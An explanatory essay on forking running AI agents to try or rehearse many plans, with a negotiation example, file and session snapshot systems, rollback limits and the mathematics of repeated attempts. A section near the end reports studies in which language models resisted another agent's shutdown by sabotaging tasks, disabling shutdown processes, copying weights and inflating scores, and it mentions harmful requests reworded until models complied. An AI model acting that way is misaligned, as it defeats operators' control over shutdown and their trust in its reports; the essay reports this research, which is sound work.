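# Forking copies of an AI agent to explore and rehearse plans

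## An agent that copies itself to choose a plan

An AI agent is a computer program that takes many actions in the world to pursue a task, such as repairing software or arranging a purchase. Because the agent is software, its operator can stop it mid-task, copy it with everything it has learned so far, and let the copies carry on separately. Programmers call this forking, after fork, the operating-system call that duplicates a running program. Several writers on the future of AI have argued that forking would give digital agents a large advantage over people. An agent could try out hundreds of plans, or practise one plan hundreds of times, and then act only on the best result. A person preparing for an important meeting can practise with a friend only a few times, and cannot return to a fresh state afterwards.

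Suppose a company wants to buy a small haulage firm, and an AI agent will negotiate for it in a single video call with the owner. The agent succeeds if she agrees on the call to sell for £2 million or less. Otherwise she will sell to someone else. Say the agent has a 30% chance of success without special preparation. If the company can fork the agent a thousand times before the call, how much should that improve the agent's chances?

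### What there is to copy

The agent in this example is a language model with some software around it. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. The model's input, called its context, contains the instructions, the documents and the record of the task so far. The software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Some of the resulting text consists of commands to tools that search the web, edit files or send email, and the results go back into the context. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a proposal for building this kind of branching into the operating system,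 describes the cycle as reasoning and then acting, and warns that any action may have irreversible side effects.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, treats an agent's state as its workspace, meaning the files it has produced, together with its context. Copying both produces two agents at the same point in the same task. The copies soon diverge because their random draws differ, and one different choice early on can lead to a different plan. The study ran the same model eight times from the same empty state on one programming problem. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps stayed wide even after much more computation.

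Forking an agent means copying it while it is running, with its memory of the task so far, so that the copies continue separately from the same point. Each continuation is a branch. A snapshot is a saved state from which work can restart. The company will also need a judge, which scores the branches so that the company can choose between them. The judge can be a test, a trained model or a person. Committing means letting one branch's result take effect outside the exploration and dropping the others. In the example, one copy joins the call and the other 999 stop. Wang and Zheng enforce this strictly for files. The original is read-only while branches exist, each branch writes its changes to a private layer, and the system invalidates the other branches as soon as one commits.

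On the owner's side, a rehearsal runs a plan in a simulation of the situation, including the people in it, before anyone acts. The call itself is a real attempt, meaning an action that others can observe and nobody can fully undo.

All this copying uses inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model rather than to train it. Cai and colleagues gave single runs budgets worth roughly $60 to $1,000, so a thousand such runs would cost roughly $60,000 to $1 million. Those runs lasted from several hours to several days, though, so a half-hour practice call should cost far less.

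This kind of forking already works on engineering problems. In the main experiment of Cai and colleagues, four copies start and the highest scorer becomes the leader. After a third of the budget is used, and again after two-thirds, the leader splits into four branches. Each branch gets about 6% of the total budget, an automatic grader scores them all, and only the best one continues. Across 13 tasks, with scores rescaled to a common range from 0 to 1, this method averaged 0.78, against 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run on the same budget. Only part of that gain comes from forking. The new branches inherited the leader's files but started with an empty chat history, which seems to have made them less bound to the leader's way of thinking. On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tried branches that kept the history, which is forking in the full sense used here. These averaged 0.57, against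 0.45 for the single run. Feedback was also unusually easy to get in these tasks, because the grader scored every submission by a fixed rule, as often as the agent submitted, whereas the owner of the haulage firm will answer only once.

### Real attempts, candidate plans and rehearsals

People who say that an agent could "try a thousand times" may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean a thousand real attempts. If the company would be happy with any haulage firm, it could send ten copies of the agent to ten different owners. If each copy has a 30% chance of a deal and the owners decide independently, the chance of at least one deal is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The company doesn't have to guess beforehand which copy will do best, because it finds out from the owners' decisions. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist who writes about AI, gives a larger example in *What fully automated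 firms will look like*, where a hundred copies of Elon Musk are each sent into a different industry with $100 million of seed money. But making many real attempts doesn't help a company that wants one particular firm whose owner will take only one call.

Or they may mean a thousand candidate plans. Each branch works out an opening offer, a line of argument and a list of concessions, and a judge picks one plan (researchers call this best-of-n). Suppose the plans would succeed 30% of the time on average if the agent used them, and the best of them 55% of the time. A judge that finds the best plan raises the company's chance from 30% to 55%, while one that picks no better than chance leaves it at 30%. Either way, the company's chance stays below the 97% that came from having ten owners, because the company still makes only one real attempt, which can fail even with the best plan.

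The remaining possibility is for each branch to rehearse the whole conversation with another model, which plays the owner based on whatever the company knows about her. If a branch offends the simulated owner in the tenth minute, the company can go back to a snapshot from the ninth and try something else. Rehearsal can produce both a score for each plan and a copy of the agent with the rehearsed conversation in its context. The score, however, only measures how the simulated owner responds. If she accepts a plan in 900 of 1,000 rehearsals, that 90% rate doesn't establish how likely the real owner is to accept it.

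An agent can combine all of these, and probably would. The distinction matters because people can easily apply an impressive number for one of them to another, where it no longer holds.

### Who has made the claim

The idea predates today's language models. Early versions concern emulations, software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, testing them and using the best performers to build the template for the next generation. The other copies would accept deletion. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) described a similar way for a digital mind to test changes to its own design. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described an emulation economy in which most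 of the work is done by "spurs", copies that are created at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close.

Holden Karnofsky has made the claim most directly, writing about digital people, whom he defines in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* as computer simulations of specific people in virtual environments. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on the site Cold Takes, he says that they could copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem or to learning a skill, keep only the most successful version, and then make many copies of it. That version has lived through the successful approach, so copying it preserves more than a written plan would. The tasks he names don't involve an opponent.

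His passage on bias is closer to the haulage negotiation. He suggests that digital people could have copies of themselves hear arguments from speakers of different apparent race or gender, then check whether the copies reach different conclusions. This would test how a mind responds to persuasion by using exact copies of that mind. The experiment depends on the listener being digital and making the copies herself, but the owner of the haulage firm is not digital and has not made any copies.

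Patel applies the idea to companies. *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes what a firm would be like if it were staffed and managed entirely by AI systems that could do basically anything a human can do. The firm's chief executive is "mega-Sundar", an AI successor to Google's Sundar Pichai. In one scene, mega-Sundar wonders how the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, would respond if Google bought eBay to challenge Amazon. It rehearses the purchase and the regulator's response by simulating three years of market dynamics. After seeing the likely outcome, it has five minutes of datacentre time left and decides to "evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies". Patel thinks a company might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on inference compute for such an executive, since one good strategic decision could be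 worth billions.

Patel calls the essay loose speculation and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. That figure covers his whole picture of automated firms, including copying staff, merging what they learn and replicating successful teams. He gives no separate probability that simulating a regulator would work. Shulman, Hanson and Karnofsky reason from what copying would make possible and offer no experiments in which copies compete and the winner goes on to beat a human opponent.

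Patel also says, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, that planning inside a firm needs to be checked against some outside measure of success. In a market economy, that measure is profit and loss. A firm that grows too large may keep improving its plans by its own internal standards while moving away from what customers will pay for. He adds that the balance may shift towards larger firms as companies become more like software.

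Branwen's own argument, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, is more general. He describes many systems as having two levels of learning. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it learns from real outcomes, such as an animal dying or a company going bankrupt. The inner level is fast and learns efficiently from little data, but it can pursue the wrong target. He asks the reader to imagine running a business with no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt. After years of decisions, perhaps billions of them, the owner gets a single bit of information and can't tell which decisions led to the outcome.

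Rehearsal is attractive because planning inside a model of the world avoids much of that waste. Branwen's example is PILCO, which learns a model of its surroundings and then plans within it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 tries, while standard methods that adjust behaviour based on the result of each try can struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it was limited to problems not much harder than the pole.

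The inner level goes wrong when its measure of success diverges from the outer level's. Branwen discusses game-playing agents that learned capture-the-flag partly from points scored during the match. Agents learn quickly from such frequent feedback, but they can pile up points while neglecting their team and losing the game. The designers therefore added a slower round of selection based on who won. In the haulage example, the simulated owner's "yes" corresponds to the points and the real owner's answer to the match result. Unlike the game designers, the company sees only one result, and by then it has already committed.

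### The argument in five premises

The advantage of forking depends on what it is compared with. If forking raises the chance of a deal from 30% to 55%, its advantage over the same agent without forks is 25 percentage points. But if the company had used the same inference compute to let a single copy prepare for longer, the chance might have risen to, say, 45%. Forking would then account for only 10 of the 25 points. This is why Cai and colleagues held the budget equal when they compared their method with a single run.

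The argument that forking gives a large advantage in a case like this one has five premises:

1. It is possible to fork both the agent and its situation. For the agent this means copying its files and context. For the situation it means having something that responds as the owner would, and that the company can reset.
2. More branches give a better best branch. Somewhere among the thousand there is a plan clearly better than the one the agent would have used anyway, and better than the best of the first ten.
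3. The agent can tell which branch is best, before the call and without asking the owner.
4. Rehearsal transfers, meaning that plans which succeed with the simulated owner tend to succeed with the real one.
5. The edge survives opponents who react and who have means of their own. The owner may notice that the agent has an answer ready for everything and grow wary. She may ask for a week to think, call a lawyer, or bring an agent too.

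An exchange in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* shows how people come to disagree about the fifth premise. The author's friend argued that the world reacts to attacks in a way that a computer doesn't. An attacker can suddenly take control of a computer running the FreeBSD operating system, but people adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they can't explain, and society pushes back. The author replied that some people in history have won that kind of power over others, so a superintelligent AI could too.

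Some uses of forking don't need all five premises. A company that sends copies to many owners can do without the third and fourth, because it can judge the copies by the owners' answers and nothing has to carry over from a simulation. Choosing among written plans requires a judge but no simulated owner. Rehearsing for a single call requires all five premises, and the others can't make up for a weak one. For example, a thousand excellent practice runs are of little use if the simulated owner wants a quick sale and the real one wants to keep her drivers employed.

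## Copying an agent and copying its situation

The first premise combines a claim about the agent with a claim about the world it acts on. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, separates the two by describing the state of a task at time t as a pair, (Eₜ, Wₜ). Eₜ is the agent's context, including the information and beliefs it contains, and Wₜ is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside it. An operator can always restore an earlier Eₜ by cutting the context back to its earlier length. Whether an operator can restore an earlier Wₜ (roll it back) depends on what the agent has done since then. For example, a web search changes nothing that would need restoring, but signing a contract might.

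Copying the agent itself takes few resources. A thousand copies can run from one set of weights. The context is text, and 100,000 tokens of it take up less than a megabyte. The computer also stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. These can take up far more space than the text, but the copies can share those from before the fork, or the computer can recompute them from the context.

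The situation is harder to copy, and how much harder depends on who owns each part of it.

### Files

Wang and Zheng built BranchFS, which forks files using a technique known as copy-on-write. Each branch has a private layer that starts empty. The first time the branch changes a file, BranchFS copies the file into this layer, and the branch uses the copy from then on. When the branch reads a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own layer, then in the layers of any branches it descends from, and finally in the original folder. A deleted file leaves a marker in the layer so that the original doesn't reappear.

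A new branch is only an empty layer, so the size of the project barely affects how long it takes to create one. On a laptop processor, creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files and 310 microseconds for one of 10,000. Committing a one-kilobyte change took 317 microseconds, and a one-megabyte change took about 2 milliseconds. A call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so forking the files adds almost nothing to the running time.

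Branches can have their own branches. Suppose an agent has three ideas for repairing a program and can carry out each in two ways. Three branches start from the original files. Each then freezes its files and starts two more, so six attempts run at once and none can see another's changes. The first of each pair to pass the tests commits to the branch above it, and the other becomes invalid. That upper branch can then commit to the original, which invalidates the other two upper branches and everything beneath them. Because only one branch in each group can commit, nobody has to reconcile two versions of a file.

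A race like this selects the first branch that passes, which may not be the best one. That is fine when only passing the tests matters. For a choice like the haulage company's, Wang and Zheng's software library can instead run all the candidates to the end and commit the one with the highest score.

The working prototype covers only files. Wang and Zheng also propose a new operating-system call that would fork running programs and reliably stop the ones in losing branches, but so far they have only designed it.

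### Running programs

Many tasks depend on a program that has been running for a while and holds a lot of data in memory, which a copy of the files doesn't include. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Nvidia that forks the whole running session, including its programs, memory, files and internal network connections. The system applies copy-on-write to memory in four-kilobyte blocks, so all the branches share a block until one of them writes to it.

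Forking a live session was tested on Innovus, a commercial program for laying out computer chips. The usual way to duplicate an Innovus session is to save it to disk and load it into a second copy of the program, which took 86.5 seconds for one chip design. Forking took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, forking cut the time from 185.7 seconds to 3.

Forking saves less memory as the branches diverge. On the smaller design, six separate sessions needed 25.1 gigabytes, and six forked ones needed 7.5. After each branch had done some checks and edits, the figures were 27.9 and 12.2. On the larger design, the saving shrank from 72% just after the fork to 34% after the same kind of work. Each extra branch on the smaller design used about 1.4 gigabytes once it had done some work, so a thousand would need roughly 1.4 terabytes, compared with about 4.6 for separate sessions. The test servers had about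 three-quarters of a terabyte of memory each.

Faster forking shortens the whole job only if starting the tool takes much of the time. In a second test, a program that checks chip layouts for rule violations had to restart for every candidate repair without forking. Forking cut ten rounds on the slowest design from 23.7 hours to 2.5 and roughly halved the time on small designs. These runs replayed recorded tool commands, so the times exclude the language model's thinking. In the Innovus workflow, most of the time is spent routing the wires, which takes minutes per attempt no matter how quickly the session forks.

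### Services that belong to someone else

Forking an agent's session doesn't copy the outside services it uses. If the agent updates a customer database on another company's server, restoring the agent's own files and programs won't reverse the update. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem with a program that sits between the agent and the service. If the agent asks a database to delete ten customer records, Planarian saves the records, passes on the request and notes how to put them back. To return to an earlier snapshot, it restores the agent's files and programs and undoes the requests made since then, most recent first. It rejects any request it can't work out how to undo. The prototype does this for databases and assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

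A service that can only undo actions doesn't support forking. If two branches use the same online calendar and one books a meeting at three o'clock, the other finds that time taken, when it should see the calendar as it was at the fork. The agent could try the two plans one after the other, cancelling the first booking before making the second, but not side by side. Planarian therefore cuts a forked copy off from any service that only allows undoing. To support forking, a service has to provide separate branches itself, as the databases Neon and Dolt do.

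All this adds little time. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every tool call made the work 1% slower, compared with 20% for a method that saves everything each time. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian also had to keep the remote side consistent, the slowdown was 3%.

In the platform game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as the same agent without them. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Some of the gain came from taking the snapshots, which changes the timing of the game. An agent whose game was saved but never restored also beat the plain version, though by less than the full system did. When Planarian restores a game, it leaves the agent's context alone, so the agent goes back to the ledge before the fall and remembers falling. The company dealing with the owner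 of the haulage firm can reset only its agent, so she will still remember a bad call after the agent has been made to forget it.

### Why some effects stay

Since the 1980s, database engineers have used sagas, which pair actions with other actions that reverse them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies sagas to AI agents but notes that they don't always work, since "an email sent cannot be unsent". *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that this is because the agent doesn't own what it has changed. Once an email arrives, the recipient has a copy on her own machine. The sender can ask her to ignore it, but only by sending another message, which reveals the change of mind.

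A bank may send a payment back, but the records will then show two transfers instead of none, and the seller may already have shipped the goods or turned away another buyer. People's memories are even harder to reverse, because the company can't make the owner forget what she has heard. If the agent opens at £1.6 million and she refuses, she will still know it was willing to try that price. Time also passes, so an offer that was open on Monday may have lapsed by Thursday.

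Rolling back only the agent can make things worse. If it returns to a snapshot from before a payment, it has no record of having paid and may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports problems with repeated or leftover effects across 12 widely used agent frameworks, including one that sent emails twice. None of the 12 ensured that an action took effect exactly once. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism for tying outside effects to an agent's snapshots. *Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works on long-running agents, only 27 of which offer any form of rollback.

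Wang and Zheng suggest holding everything a branch sends until that branch commits. This would work for a letter of thanks, but not for a question whose answer the agent needs before it can continue, and a negotiation consists largely of such questions.

The other remedy is to change the services. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside systems accept a label for each task, reverse everything done under that label on request, and give each parallel agent a private branch of the system's data. A booking site or an accounting system could do this if its owners thought it worth the trouble. The branch would copy the system's records but not the people who read them.

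### Three tasks compared

A coding task comes closest to meeting the first premise. The program, its tests and a practice database can sit on one machine, so the operator can fork nearly everything. Existing products haven't always done so. When Wang and Zheng wrote, the coding agent Claude Code saved individual files but missed changes made by commands, such as those that install packages.

Forking the situation quickly becomes more valuable as the task gets longer. Suppose a repair takes ten steps, each of which works half the time, and the agent sees at once whether a step has failed. If it saves a snapshot after every success, it needs an average of 20 tries to finish. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs an average of 2,046. A game like Mario is similar because the hazards come one after another.

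Only part of this is possible when the agent works with an outside service. Suppose the sixth of the ten steps is a sealed bid to a supplier who will consider only one. Snapshots reduce the work of reaching that step and of finishing the task after it, but the bid still succeeds only half the time. However many branches the agent uses on the other steps, its chance of completing the task can't exceed 50% unless it improves the bid before sending it.

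In the haulage negotiation, almost every step is like the bid. If the call has ten delicate moments and the agent handles each one well 90% of the time, it handles all ten well about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The company can still fork the agent while the owner is talking, so that a hundred branches each draft a reply and a judge chooses one for the agent to speak. But the company would learn only how she responds to that reply, not how she would have responded to the other 99. To find out how she might respond before choosing a reply, it would need a stand-in for her.

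### The branches that lose

In all three cases, the operator ends up with branches it doesn't want. If a branch is a set of files, the operator can simply delete it to free disk space. The older arguments about forking concerned emulated people, and the main difficulty there was what to do with the unwanted branches.

People work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted. Shulman suggests that an operator who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment when the emulation worked best. The operator could then start a new copy from that moment for each short task and delete it afterwards. For a longer task, one copy would first learn the background, and the operator would then take a new snapshot of that copy. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on anything that takes less than about an hour.

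Shulman expects more from repeated rounds of training and selection, because their gains build up. If the hardware has room for 1,000 copies and each round selects one, the other 999 have to be deleted to make room for the next round. So the scheme works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that would accept it a superorganism.

Shulman gives several reasons why they might. Some people, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, think that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories and character, in whatever body. On that view, being deleted and replaced by a copy from last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman also cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the target faculty leaned towards the view that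 the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. But as Shulman points out, the survey asked about a later version of oneself, while a losing branch would be asked to die for a sibling copy.

Other copies might accept deletion for the sake of something they valued more than themselves, as a soldier might accept death. Operators could choose to emulate people with suitable views, and use the same training experiments to strengthen those views. If copying drives wages down to the cost of the hardware, competition would favor superorganisms, because even a modest gain in productivity would let them outbid emulations that wanted to stay alive.

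In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values are as easy to achieve as Shulman supposes. Species and human organisations achieve considerable loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. A mind's values may not be stored separately in a form that can be copied unchanged into another mind, and copies that adapt to different work may come to want different things. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of effort.

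He also thinks that contracts and property rights would secure most of the gains without any special loyalty. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Every copy would then remember having agreed. This is a strong reply for the kind of forking considered here. A thousand copies that exist for one afternoon have little time to grow apart, and they can keep one bargain without sharing the aims of a whole civilisation. Shulman has to assume much more, since he wants to explain how superorganisms could come to dominate an economy.

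An agent may agree to terms before it is copied and still object to them when it finds that it is the copy. Karnofsky imagines a digital person who orders a temporary copy to help with a work report, then wakes up in a hotel room and discovers that he is the copy. He protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The original offers him three choices. He can write his half of the report, have a good dinner and go to sleep for the last time, and the original will carry on their life without the memory of that day. He can help and then retire, living much as before but at a very slow speed among other retired copies. Or he can stay at full speed as a kind of identical twin, but then neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again.

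Retiring copies to run at slow speed avoids deleting them and takes little computation. If the computation a mind needs is proportional to its speed, 9,990 retired copies at a thousandth of normal speed would need about as much as ten at full speed, although each would still take up storage. In a footnote to *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, Karnofsky treats this kind of retirement as a form of compensation. He adds that a digital person could examine his own state of mind to estimate beforehand whether a copy would cooperate, because the copy would start out with the same state of mind.

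### How language models treat the ending of other agents

Operators don't ask today's agents for consent before forking them. It is also not entirely clear what ends when an operator drops a branch. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of digital minds, distinguishes between the model, the hardware instances that run it and the thread, which is the succession of instances that carries on one conversation. Dropping a branch ends a thread but leaves the model unchanged. If threads were what mattered morally, keeping the weights would do little for them. TimeTravelContainer happens to offer something close to retirement for a branch, because it can write an idle branch to disk, storing only the memory that differs from other live branches, and resume it later.

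Whatever their moral status, agents can act to prevent one another's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that put another AI agent at risk of shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one such task, in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The models only learned of the other agent and their past dealings with it, and nobody asked them to protect it. All eight still tried to protect it in some way, such as by introducing deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown process or copying its weights elsewhere. They did so more often when the other agent had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%.

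*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, supports the main finding and the effect of past cooperation. It also compared an agent facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and found no significant difference in how the models behaved. This suggests that the models were not showing special loyalty to other machines. They may have learned from human writing to stand by a good colleague.

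A losing branch differs from the agents in these experiments. It has the same past as its siblings but has never worked with them, and deleting it leaves the model running. The results are more relevant to the judge. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways models protect one another. A language model that scores the branches might be too generous to weak ones if it knows that a low score means deletion. An operator could guard against this by not telling the judge what the scores are for.

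### Discarding and merging

Discarding the losing branches also discards any correct work in them. Suppose a program has five bugs, the winning branch fixes three of them, and a losing branch fixes the other two in separate files. Combining their changes would fix all five, but BranchFS can't do this yet. Wang and Zheng plan to start by merging branches that changed different files, then detect when two branches changed the same file, and eventually merge changes based on their meaning. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes that outside services provide a similar merging step that would expose conflicts. Even changes to separate files can conflict, for example if one branch renames a function that another branch's new code calls.

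Merging minds looks harder. Sotala mentions research on "mind coalescence", the joining of once-separate minds, as a possibility for emulations. Hanson objects to relying on it, arguing that if copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to combine all their adaptations in one mind. An operator who allows only brief copies of a single central version would then lose much of what the copies learn, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

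Language-model agents have an easier route, because one branch can leave notes for another. Planarian attaches a description to each snapshot, covering the situation and what happened to earlier attempts that started there. An agent that returns to the snapshot receives this description. A short note that a plan failed may be more useful than the full record of the attempt. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, branches seemed to benefit from starting with an empty chat history.

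The haulage company has to select what to keep from its rehearsals. A half-hour call contains perhaps 4,500 words, or 6,000 tokens, so a thousand rehearsals would produce about six million tokens. A fifty-word note on each would reduce this to around 67,000. The notes could also show patterns that aren't visible in any single branch. Suppose the agent mentioned redundancies before discussing the price in 400 of the rehearsals, and the simulated owner ended the call in 340 of them. The winning branch may never have mentioned redundancies. If the company keeps only that branch, its agent will go into the real call without knowing that the subject is dangerous, and the owner may well raise it.

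## Many independent attempts at one task

The second premise is that the best branch improves as the number of branches grows. This is easiest to test on tasks that an attempt either passes or fails, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. On such tasks, more branches help if they raise coverage (also called pass@k), the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. For a single task, coverage is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

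Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The earlier figure of 97% for ten owners came from this formula, with p = 0.3 and k = 10. It would be too high if the owners knew each other and compared notes. For harder tasks, the formula gives these values:

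| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Each attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. At p = 0.1, the first attempt adds 10 percentage points, the eleventh adds 3.5 and the fifty-first adds about 0.05. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts, which is 30 when p is 0.1 and 3,000 when p is 0.001.

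To measure coverage, researchers usually run more than k attempts and calculate how often a random group of k would include a success. For example, if two of five attempts succeed, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 70%. *MolmoWeb* (2026) applied this method to an agent that carries out tasks on websites, with five runs per task. Coverage was more than 20 percentage points higher with four runs than with one.

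Coverage measures only whether at least one branch succeeds, so the company still needs a way to identify that branch. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), coverage kept rising up to 16 attempts, but no method of choosing an attempt had a success rate as high as the coverage.

### Why the average rises more slowly

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs and requests from open-source software projects. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time with one attempt. Some of the tests gave inconsistent results, so a bad solution could have passed by luck, but the solve rates were similar when the affected problems were excluded.

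The model's 15.9% success rate on a single attempt is an average over very different problems. It solved some of them nearly every time and others almost never. As a result, five attempts solved 29.6% of the problems, and even 250 left 44% unsolved. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 25 attempts nearly 99%.

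Newer models show the same pattern. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents that develop software by operating a computer. On its 29 game tasks, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved about 22 within three. It solved ten of the 18 on all three attempts, so repeated attempts didn't help on those. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), an attempt had to answer both parts of a two-part problem correctly. The best of eight models solved 19.6% of the problems with one attempt and 38.4% with 128, slightly less than double.

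Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the formula for one task produces this slower average. On a single task, each extra attempt multiplies the chance of complete failure by the same number, 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. But Brown and colleagues had found that the average over many tasks roughly follows a power law:

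−log(coverage) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. Under a power law, halving that share requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, whereas halving the chance that every attempt fails on a single task requires only a fixed number of extra attempts.

A simple case shows how the power law arises. Suppose the values of p for different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). One attempt solves half the tasks and nine solve 90%, but reaching 99% takes 99 attempts. For a single task with p = 0.5, the chance of success passes 99% after seven attempts. The mix of tasks needs more because those with very small p make up a growing share of the unsolved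 tasks as the easier ones are solved.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average share of tasks left unsolved falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. A small b therefore means that many tasks are nearly impossible. If b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

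They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers kept rewording until a model complied. Each problem and each request followed the exponential curve. Most of the averages followed a power law, but the average for one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster because the model eventually complied with every request, leaving no nearly impossible cases to slow the average down.

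By estimating how p varies across tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues could forecast the exponent with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. An operator could similarly use a small trial to find out whether another thousand branches are likely to solve the remaining tasks.

### Coverage by guessing

Some of the gain from repeated attempts may be luck. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many of the answers are common numbers, which a model can hit by guessing enough times. The increase may therefore not show that the model knew far more mathematics than its first answers indicated.

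To test this, they listed the most frequent answers in the training problems and submitted them in order, without reading the question. This did better than sampling from any Pythia model they examined. They also read ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine of them.

Stronger models do better than guessing, but most of their advantage comes from their first few attempts. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B reached 97% coverage, while guessing from the list of common answers reached 73%. Ten attempts by the model followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%, so using the model for the last 990 attempts added only six points.

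This objection is strongest when answers are short and come from a small set. It has little force against SWE-bench Lite, since nobody repairs a program by submitting common repairs in order. In the haulage negotiation, it applies more to some parts of a plan, such as the price, than to others. If the owner's lowest acceptable price is between £1 million and £2 million, a thousand branches naming prices £1,000 apart across that range are bound to include one very close to it, which would give full coverage without any understanding of the owner.

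### Branches that fail together

The coverage formula also requires that attempts fail independently, and copies of one agent often don't. Suppose the company's agent has concluded from the accounts that the owner wants to retire, and every branch bases its plan on this. The conclusion has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each plan has a 50% chance of being acceptable to her. If it is false, none of the plans would work.

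Each plan then has a 30% chance overall, as in the original example. With ten independent plans, the chance that at least one would work is 97%. With the shared assumption, it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or 59.9%. Adding more plans can't raise it above 60%, because there is a 40% chance that the assumption is false and every plan fails.

Varying the assumption helps much more than adding copies. Suppose the owner either wants to retire or wants above all to protect her drivers' jobs. If the same ten branches are split evenly between these two assumptions, five plans always rest on the right one, and the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

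Copies diverge because the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. At the lowest setting it always picks the most probable one, so a thousand copies would write nearly the same plan. Brown and colleagues relied on temperature alone, but thought that higher-level differences between attempts might work better. They mention AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that gave attempts different descriptive tags. An operator can also give branches different instructions or tools, so that one reads the company's accounts while another reads the local newspaper.

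The timing of the fork matters too, because every branch inherits what the agent has already concluded, such as that the owner wants to retire. If the company forks the agent before it reads the accounts, some of the branches may interpret them differently.

Random choice can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set from programming contests, and no model solved any. They suspect the models had seen too little code in training. For such a model p is nearly zero, and so is coverage at any feasible k.

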